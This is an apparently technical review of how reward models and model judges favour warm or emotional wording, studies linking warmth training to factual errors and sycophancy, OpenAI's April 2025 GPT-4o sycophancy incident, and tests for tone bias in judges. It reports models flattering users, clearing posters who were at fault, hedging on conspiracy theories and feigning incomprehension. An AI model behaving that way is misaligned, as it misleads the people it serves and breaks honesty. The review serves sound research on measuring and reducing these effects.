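With the bonus, the warm answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the blunt one's. Dividing 0.1 by $\beta$ gives 1, so training makes the warm answer $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the blunt one. Without the bonus, its reward is 0.4 lower, and its odds shrink to $e^{-4}$, or about 1 to 55. With the bonus, average reward rises slightly during training, from 1.05 to 1.07, while average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.71, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model had improved.

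By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 in favor of the warm, flawed answer means that raters choose it in 52.5% of comparisons. With equal starting odds and $\beta = 1$, the trained model would also give it a probability of 52.5%. A smaller $\beta$ raises this probability, to 73% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.3 leaves the warm answer with the lower reward but still raises its final probability from 2% to 27%.

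A penalty on emotion has the opposite effect. Judges mark emotional answers down on maths and science questions. Suppose the correct answer is emotional and loses 0.5. Its reward is then 0.5, against 0.6 for a flawed answer in plain words, and its probability after training is 27% instead of 98%. A penalty of this size is realistic for some judges, since Lukassen and colleagues found that a sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the probability that the median typed decision model gave the better answer by about that much. The same penalty does no harm if the flawed answer is the emotional one. A model could therefore learn to write plainly about maths and emotionally about personal troubles, depending on which judge graded which questions. Lukassen and colleagues tested only the judges and did not train a model on their scores.

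### When a bonus changes behaviour

The trained model's behaviour depends on more than the average reward. Let $p$ be the share of warm answers before training, and let $M_w$ and $M_b$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the warm and the blunt answers. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of any such behaviour changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)(M_w - M_b)}{p M_w + (1-p) M_b}.$$

The model's earlier training limits how much the reward can change its behavior, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always gives the warm, flawed answer. If that answer starts at a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the same bonus raises it only to 2.7%.

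The exponential also gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose every blunt answer gets a reward of 1.0, while 90% of warm answers get 0.8 and the other 10% get 1.4. Warm answers then average 0.86, less than blunt ones. Under a strong penalty for drift ($\beta = 1$), the share of warm answers falls from 50% to 47%. Under a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), it rises to 85%, because the few warm answers with a reward of 1.4 get most of the weight. A developer who compares only average rewards can miss this increase.

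In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favour agreement with a user's false belief, and that behaviour shifted in the direction the rewards favoured in every configuration they tried. They studied agreement, not warm wording. The same mathematics applies to both, but other evidence is needed to estimate the size of any extra reward for warmth.

### What raters preferred in requests for advice

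Preference data is one place where a reward for warm wording could enter training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, searched three public datasets and found 1,404 requests for personal advice, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o labelled every answer using the tests in their benchmark ELEPHANT, which measures how far an answer protects the user's self-image. On other answers, GPT-4o's labels had matched the majority judgement of students and researchers in at least 83% of cases on every measure.

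| Behaviour | What it means | More common in preferred answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassuring the user and showing empathy without criticism | Yes |
| Indirect language | Hedging, and suggesting instead of telling | Yes |
| Indirect action | Advising ways to cope that leave the situation as it is | No difference found |
| Accepting the framing | Adopting the user's assumptions without question | No difference found |

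Cheng and colleagues class the first two behaviours in the table as expression and the other two as substance. So the raters in these datasets rewarded how an answer addressed the user, and there is no sign that they rewarded advice for leaving the user's assumptions unchallenged. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give caring phrases higher scores. The comparison left out the benchmark's fifth behaviour, moral endorsement, which means telling users they did nothing wrong when other people think they did.

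The result is a correlation, so the validation may simply accompany other differences between preferred and rejected answers, such as completeness. UltraFeedback, which supplied 99 of the 1,404 requests, contains AI feedback, so not every preference came from a person.

Emotional validation is also not always a flaw. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, notes that ELEPHANT's validation test flags any acknowledgment of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In the pay example, "I can see why you hoped it would even out, but you'd end up 4% lower" would count as validating. Raters who preferred it to the bare "No" would be rewarding good manners without any loss of accuracy.

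Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for surface features in the training data for their four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64 on the Bradley–Terry scale. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models relied on surface features more than people did. On answers the researchers had rewritten, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

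Flattery is an exception to that pattern. The reward models had no general preference for it, and they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%, so they seem to have been poor at predicting when people like flattery. The model judges strongly preferred it, by the equivalent of a bonus of 1.1 to 1.7 if the preference were the same for every pair. A developer who replaced human raters with these judges would therefore probably add a reward for flattery that was absent from the human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chat model on either signal, so how much flattery would result is unknown.

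### The words that reward models score highest

Researchers can also test a reward model directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and each model's vocabulary contains between 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

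One small model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest score to "LOVE" (4.56), followed by "felicity" and "love", with "wonder", "HOPE" and "JOY" close behind. It scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question, which suggests that emotional content outweighed grammar. A model by the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs, and the Llama model gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

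The reward models' preference for positive words depended on the question, which asked for something great. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative sentiment earned the higher rewards. Still, for the positive question, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. The researchers suspect that the rating procedure contributes to this, because raters choose the better answer and never the worse one.

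Rewards can also follow associations instead of meaning. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for sentiment. Names for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", ranked near the bottom of some lists, probably because they often appeared in unsafe or rejected training answers. A warmth bonus could arise in the same way if caring phrases happened to be more common in the answers raters accepted.

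The preference for warm wording may also come from pretraining, before raters make any choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words for agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favour words for communion, or closeness to others. It reports the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences. Two developers who train on identical ratings could therefore get reward models that differ in warmth if they start from different language models.

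These studies score single words rather than full chat responses, and a reward model may weigh "love" differently in the middle of a paragraph. Neither study trained a chat model to see whether it became more affectionate.

### Rewards that grade empathy

Some developers deliberately reward empathy in emotional support. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) tries two sources for the reward, GPT-4o as a judge and classifiers trained on people's ratings, and rescales scores from 1–5 to 0–1. *PERM* (2026) uses model judges to score three aspects of a reply, which it calls resonation, expression and reception. The reception judge estimates whether the person would feel understood.

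*PERM* combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any of them is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. Caring phrases therefore can't make up for a failure that one of the judges checks for. The reward still doesn't penalize failures that none of them checks for, and a person may feel best understood by a reply that takes their side.

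A judge can easily tell a warm reply from a cold one. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), model judges compared an empathetic answer with a terse factual one, and their verdicts on empathy matched people's almost perfectly. The answers also differed in length, which made the task easier. A reward for empathy would reliably favor warm answers, and human raters would agree with it. But an automatic score for warm wording disagreed with people on most of the same pairs, so a developer can't use that score as a substitute for judging empathy.

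The tests that follow such training often favour the same wording as the reward. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model in conversation with simulated users and grades it with a rubric that gives four points out of five for "precise validating language". *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces fixed rubrics with ones written for each turn of a conversation, and reports gains on three benchmarks under three model judges. If the reward and the test both favour validation, the gains can't show whether the advice got better. The same paper warns that its method can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

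### A reward that made a model take sides

The best evidence on a trained model comes from *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues used the RLVER method, in which a language model plays a user with a problem, and the reward is the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. These users make up 24.6% of RLVER's standard mix, and the researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%.

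They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A model judge recorded whether each reply cleared the poster without naming any fault. On 132 replies where two human annotators agreed, this judge matched them 97% of the time.

Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate at 34 to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users, the rate rose by about 3 points, or 4 according to a second judge. It rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points on average) as for those who did not (13 points).

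The model also cleared more of the posters who were not at fault (61% before training, 67 to 78% with RLVER's standard mix), so it had become more lenient towards everyone, not worse at telling the two groups apart. This can happen because, under the training formula, a model that can't see what each user wants responds to the average reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of users reward agreement by 0.4 more than candour, while the rest reward candour by 0.1 more than agreement. Agreement then earns 0.025 more on average, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its probability rises from 50 to 56% for everyone, although three quarters of users prefer candour.

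When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model cleared at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with posters who had another goal.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the users' emotion score with a model judge's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The judge couldn't see the users' private goals, and its rubric did not mention agreement. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, training with 50% validation-seeking users still produced a rate 13 points higher than training with none, compared with 17 points under the emotion score. When no users sought validation, training on the judge's rating left the model at its starting level, so the judge seems to have had no strong preference for agreement of its own. A neutral rubric is therefore not enough to make a reward neutral, probably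 because the judge could read the users' reactions in the conversation and passed on their preference. Its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76.

ELEPHANT's validation score did not rise in the trained models, and other standard tests of sycophancy and empathy showed no consistent change, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate a reward for warm wording. It does show how a reward for making people feel better can change a model's conclusions. A developer who checked only the warmth of the replies would have missed that change.

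Most of the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one user simulator. Publicly released models trained for empathy give weaker support, because they differ from their starting models in several ways at once. Five of the six that Zhang and colleagues could use cleared more of the posters who were at fault than their starting models did, even when the posters asked for honesty. For one of them, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The sixth, MINT-4B, showed no clear change. Its reward was based on a third party's view of its empathy, not on the user's reaction.

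### How much preference training adds

A warm manner may instead come from fine-tuning on example answers, which developers usually do before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage for three models whose developers had published every step. The table gives the average, in percent, of four ELEPHANT scores for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

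| Model | Before fine-tuning | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The example answers account for most of the increase. Preference training raised the score for only one of the three models. Across this test and two others, which measure whether models give in to pushback and echo users' opinions, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise was 7 points, in how often Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions.

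These results count against the idea that raters' preferences are the main source of a validating manner, at least in these three models. They don't contradict the findings of Zhang and colleagues, because ordinary preference data cover many kinds of question, while RLVER's reward depends only on how a user feels. The average in the table also leaves out moral endorsement, the behaviour that changed most in the RLVER experiment.

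Yang and colleagues' comparison can't show where the style of the example answers came from. If developers took some of them from older chat models, the answers could have passed on the preferences of the older models' raters, without any reward in the new model's training. Fine-tuning on deliberately warm examples, as in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), can also make a model warmer without a reward.

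## What models do after being trained to sound warm

Models trained to sound warm tend to make more factual mistakes and to agree more often with users who are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this the warmth causes, because fine-tuning a small model on ordinary chat conversations can have similar effects. The best-known case in a deployed product, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, involved a reward based on users' ratings, and OpenAI has not described any reward for warm wording.

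### Five models and 3,667 rewritten answers

The main study is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. It first appeared as a preprint in July 2025 under a less cautious title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to keep every fact but to use caring language, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. They checked a random 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

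They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals. Both versions of each model answered trivia questions, questions about common misconceptions, medical questions and prompts about conspiracy theories.

The warm versions made more errors on all four sets. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, and by an average of 7.4 in a regression over all the answers. This is a large change, because the original models had error rates between 4 and 35%. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), an original model confirms that the Moon landings happened, while its warm version says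 there are "lots of differing opinions out there".

The same study's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four sets, so it presumably describes particular models and prompts. Press coverage often mentions a 60% increase, which is the average relative increase. It is high partly because the original models made few errors about conspiracy theories, so a few more errors there are a large proportional increase.

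### Users who are sad or mistaken

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each condition.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
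| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| The user's wrong guess | 11.0 |
| A wrong guess and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models by 60%, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. A wrong guess made the original models less accurate and reduced the warm models' accuracy more. Adding an emotion to the wrong guess raised the gap only from 11.0 to 12.1 points, so most of the gap was already there with the guess alone.

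A developer could easily miss these errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school maths, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

### Whether the warmth causes the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduces the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

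The grading may also have introduced error, because GPT-4o marked the answers and it penalises emotional wording when it compares two answers. The researchers checked its marks against human annotations, including 235 for these four question sets, so a large distortion is less likely.

A team from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and the University of British Columbia disputed the conclusion in October 2026. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they point out that the earlier study lacked a neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with the answers unchanged. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of them: one with the original answers, one with warm rewrites, and one with adaptive rewrites, whose tone depended on the kind of question.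 The table gives the average accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine, calculated from the team's scores.

| Model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

Training on the original answers lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on warm ones lowered them by 5.9. On the conspiracy prompts, the neutral version did worse than the warm one in all three models. The team attributes most of the drop to a mismatch between long chat conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

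This is strong evidence about small models, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result for larger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models of 32 billion parameters or more, so the two studies have no controlled comparison on the same model. The INSAIT team also used about five times as many passes through each conversation and twice the learning rate, which could erase more of what a model had learned.

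The tests differ too. Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text answers, while the INSAIT team used multiple choice for medicine and misconceptions, which leaves a warm model little room to hedge. The INSAIT sycophancy test could hardly show an increase, since the three models already sided with the user in 94 to 96% of cases before warmth training. The rebuttal therefore has little bearing on how warm models respond to users' wrong guesses, where the earlier study found some of its largest gaps.

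### A judge's reward for empathy

In both comparisons, the models learned to sound warm from example answers, and no judge was involved. The experiments can therefore show the harm a warm manner does, but not that training with judges who favour warmth would cause the same harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, but they didn't test this.

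The INSAIT team ran a small experiment using the method of *PERM*, in which model judges reward empathy. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 emotional messages, with another small model, GLM-4-9B, as the judge. The judge also gave some credit for accuracy, but it had no reference answers to check against.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
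| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty on conspiracy prompts | 26% | 20% |
| Common misconceptions | 77% | 77% |
| Medicine | 61% | 63% |
| School maths | 87% | 87% |

The model became more empathetic and somewhat worse at recalling facts. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points for the 500 trivia questions and 10 points for the 125 conspiracy prompts, so the fall on trivia is borderline and the conspiracy result could be chance. The team trained one model once and did not run a comparison with a reward that ignored empathy. It also tested the model with an instruction to avoid emotional language, which may have masked errors that come with a warm manner.

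In *PERM*'s user study, more than 70% of participants preferred the model trained this way. This kind of preference test wouldn't reveal a loss of factual knowledge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It published two accounts within about a week. One, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had adjusted the model's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

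OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.06. If the main signal has 70% and the ratings 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.01, and training then favours it.

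OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. It retired GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*.

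OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, but that the other changes may also have contributed. It didn't publish a comparison with that feedback removed, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered.

OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. But neither account mentions a reward for empathy or a model judge that preferred warm wording. The episode is closer to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a reward based on simulated users' feelings made a model side with those users.

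### Anthropic's figures for newer models

Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions than the earlier Opus 4.1 in automated audits. They did much worse when they had to take over real conversations partway through. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic describes this as a trade-off between making a model warm and making it less sycophantic.

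In 2026, Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on conversations about relationships and found that it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, with improvements in other areas too. The company had noticed that Claude gave in more often when users pushed back, in 18% of conversations compared with 9% without pushback. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude "is trained to be helpful and empathetic" and hears only one side of the story. The reduction is encouraging, but evidence that warmth had been separated from sycophancy would have to include a measurement showing that Opus 4.7 is as warm as Opus 4.6.

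### Can a model stay warm and accurate?

In principle, a model can be kind about a mistake and still correct it, and some evidence on how people react supports separating tone from content. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and others found in *Science* in 2026 that people who discussed a personal conflict with an overly affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When the researchers kept the content but made the delivery more neutral, the effects were the same. Lee said the effect is about "what the AI tells you about your actions," as quoted in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Removing the warm phrases from a bad answer would therefore not make it safer.

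The link between an agreeable manner and sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters who were more or less agreeable. In nine of them, the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic, and the correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B it was −0.48.

The INSAIT team's experiments with instructions point the same way, though not on every task. When GPT-4o mini was told to behave like the user's closest friend, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73 to 62%. When it was told to be as compassionate as possible, its accuracy was 72%, although its counselling replies scored higher on empathy than the friend's (4.73 against 4.34). So more warmth didn't always mean more errors. Part of the drop under the friend instruction may also come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could mark a correct answer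 wrong if the wording differed. On school maths, however, accuracy fell with each step up in warmth.

An instruction to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate did better. It raised GPT-4o mini's empathy score slightly, from 3.67 to 3.79, left its trivia score unchanged and lowered its maths score by 3 points. Llama 3.1 8B became more empathetic and more accurate on misconceptions, medicine and maths.

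Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. When all the answers in it were warm, the three small models lost almost no accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine, but they also gained little warmth. Empathy in counselling replies rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after training on the warm chat conversations, and it fell for Qwen. The models may have stayed accurate partly because they changed less.

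These warm models also became less honest on the conspiracy prompts, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the training answers were warm only for emotional questions and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, Llama lost 8 points, DeepSeek lost 6 and Qwen gained 20. This result fits poorly with the paper's title, because it suggests that applying warmth to everything does some harm beyond what fine-tuning itself causes.

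*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the users' messages in the training data to sound blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to sound warm and calming. This was meant to show the model how to stay friendly without giving in. All four models trained this way sounded warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training. Rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but no warmer.

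Cheung and Yang measured compliance with harmful requests, not factual accuracy or agreement with false beliefs. The models' scores on MMLU fell modestly. Some of the safety may also come from evasion. In one of their examples, a user asks how to torture someone, and the model apologises and claims not to understand the question. A model that learned to respond this way to mistaken users would neither endorse nor correct their mistakes.

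The INSAIT team proposes a more direct approach, a reward that scores empathy and correctness together, but has not yet trained a model with it.

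## How to detect and reduce tone effects in a judge

Testing a model judge for a tone effect costs a few dollars, but removing the effect is harder. Lukassen and colleagues (October 2026) found that all eight typed decision models were still biased when the judgment was split into separate questions, and that a judge's confidence was little help in detecting the error. They did not test an instruction to ignore tone, neutral rewriting or reference answers. The argument for those remedies is based on how they work and on results for related biases.

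### Testing the judge on its own task

CALM's tone rewrites cover maths and science, and a judge that grades essays or customer emails may react differently. A developer therefore needs at least 100 pairs of answers from the real task, where people agree on which answer in each pair is better. Another model rewrites one answer at a time, leaving the other unchanged, in tones that occur in that task, such as apologetic or irritated. The judge sees each altered prompt once and each original prompt twice, with the better answer first in half of the pairs. The developer then calculates the excess separately for rewrites of the better answer and rewrites of the worse one. If the test rewrites only the worse answers, a judge that punishes emotion will look robust because it already rejects those answers.

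For the 150 questions with released rewrites, the whole test takes about 1,500 requests. At the prices in the October 2026 study, that costs about $11 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 7 cents with Jev, so rerunning it after each model update is affordable. The request layout should stay fixed, because moving identical text into separate fields changed 4.5% of verdicts for the median typed decision model.

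A control rewrite, in which the model rewords an answer without changing its tone, shows how many verdicts change from rewording alone. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control in another test. When they added notes such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" to the prompt, the median typed decision model changed about 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. The control note, which said the assistant was a software engineer, changed about 4. Without that control, the first result would have looked like a reaction to the group mentioned in the note.

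### Searching for biases nobody has listed

The perturbation test finds only the biases that a researcher thinks of testing. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for others. Their system starts from seven known biases, one of which is sentiment, and works in rounds:

1. A large model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it shows one of the known biases.
2. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its choices. Where it chose wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning again in more depth.
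3. The large model reads these explanations and names the tendency behind each mistake.
4. The large model rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench, to show the new tendency. If the judge makes more errors than before, the tendency joins the list.

The system found between 14 and 48 new biases in each of seven small open judges. Three of the 48 in the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are close to tone. They are preferences for emotionally appealing answers, thrilling stories and content that feels relatable. This is weak evidence because the study gives no separate error rates for these three biases, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, hardly better than guessing.

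The threshold for inclusion in the list is also low, since any rise in errors counts. One tendency made the list for Qwen3-8B after the model's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620.

BiasScope can't detect the penalty for emotional answers that Lukassen and colleagues measured, because it rewrites only the worse answer. Adding a tone that judges dislike would make them reject that answer more often, so their errors would fall and BiasScope would discard the tendency. A version that also rewrote the better answers could detect penalties as well as preferences.

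The study gives another reason to control length in a tone test. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong answer in 24.9% of the original pairs and in 46.4% after the worse answers were rewritten to show various biases. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. Much of the apparent bias probably came from the extra words, although cutting an answer can also remove content.

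### Asking a model to spot the bias

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tried a simpler check: they asked two models to look for bias in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional wording in 96% of the prompts that had it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. Claude named a different bias in the other 28%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover only prompts that contained a bias, so they don't show how often the models would raise a false alarm on a clean prompt, which matters with a model that always reports a bias. A model can also spot the tone and still be swayed by it. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo kept only 65% of its verdicts in the tone test.

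A model could still use the check to flag pairs in which one answer is much more emotional than the other, so that people can grade those pairs themselves.

### Telling the judge to ignore tone

Ye and colleagues recommend adding protective phrases to the judge's prompt, such as an instruction to disregard the identity of the person being evaluated. For tone, the phrase might be "Do not let the emotional tone of an answer influence your decision."

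The best available clue to whether telling a judge to ignore tone would work comes from tests of answer length. In the October 2026 study, judges were instructed not to let the length of an answer influence them. Padding the better answer with redundant sentences still lowered the accuracy of the median 2026 model judge from 0.97 to 0.85, and all five of these judges met the criterion for a bias. Padding is arguably a real fault, so part of this penalty may be fair. All eight typed decision models also favoured one position over the other, despite being instructed to ignore the order of the answers.

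These results show that such an instruction doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow it. It may still have some effect, but these results don't measure that, because every judge received the instruction. A developer can measure the effect by running the tone test with and without the instruction.

A judge that ignored tone completely would overlook real faults, such as a chatbot scolding its users. It may be better to ask the judge which answer is more correct and complete, and to grade manner separately.

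### Rewriting both answers in a neutral tone

Developers can ask about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, which corrects for position bias without relying on the judge to ignore position. With the eight typed decision models, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

Neutral rewriting applies the same idea to tone. Before the judge sees the answers, another model rewords both in plain language. The angry answer about the two cars, for example, might become "The red car costs $60, so the two cars cost $160 together." If both answers have the same tone, the judge can't favor one for its tone.

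The judge then grades the rewriter's text, which may differ from the original in substance. Lai and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this happens. They told their rewriting model to keep the final answer word for word, and had another model check whether the worse answers matched the correct ones before and after rewriting. The share that matched rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, so about 2 in 100 wrong answers seem to have become right. Their rewrites were meant to introduce a bias, and a plain rewrite might change the substance more or less often.

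Neutral rewriting can also remove the difference the judge is supposed to find. A plain version of "boom, you got the mag price" would lose the unclear wording that made it the worse answer. To check for this, a developer can rewrite pairs that had no emotional wording and see whether the judge still picks the better answer as often.

If the grades serve as a training reward, neutral rewriting has another drawback. The trained model gets no signal about its manner, because the judge sees only the rewritten answers.

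### Reference answers

With a reference answer, the judge checks whether each answer reaches a known result instead of choosing the better one. Tone then has less influence, because the judge only has to compare the $160 in "$160, for crying out loud" with the reference. In the tone tests, both answers were correct, so a judge that only checked results would have called the pairs ties instead of switching to the less clear answer.

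A reference answer can help a judge check whether a sum is right, but not which of two answers explained it better. If the judge has to choose a winner anyway, tone may still decide the result. There is also no reference answer for a letter of condolence or for advice about a quarrel.

If there is no reference answer, the judge can work out its own. Ye and colleagues told judges to solve the user's question step by step before comparing the answers. Most judges then agreed with the dataset's preferred answer more often, with gains from 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo to 7% for GLM-4. The test used everyday questions without emotional rewrites, so it doesn't show whether reasoning first makes judges less sensitive to tone. Reasoning first can also worsen a bias, as it did for some judges that marked down arguments they disagreed with.

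### One question per criterion

Developers often split a judgment into parts, hoping that a flaw in one respect won't affect the rest. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with the typed decision models. They replaced the single question of which answer was better with six questions about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and averaged the six probabilities.

The table shows how often each model kept its verdict after a tone rewrite, and how much the rewrite changed the probability of the rewritten answer. Both measures cover rewrites of the better and the worse answer.

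| Model | Verdicts kept, one question | Verdicts kept, six questions | Change in probability, one question | Change in probability, six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 63% | 63% | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Kev 4B | 61% | 65% | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Tev1 4B | 75% | 69% | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Solar Decide | 75% | 79% | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| D1 | 65% | 62% | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Perplexity Decider | 71% | 70% | −0.27 | −0.26 |
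| Clef | 71% | 83% | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Clef Flash | 73% | 76% | −0.23 | −0.15 |

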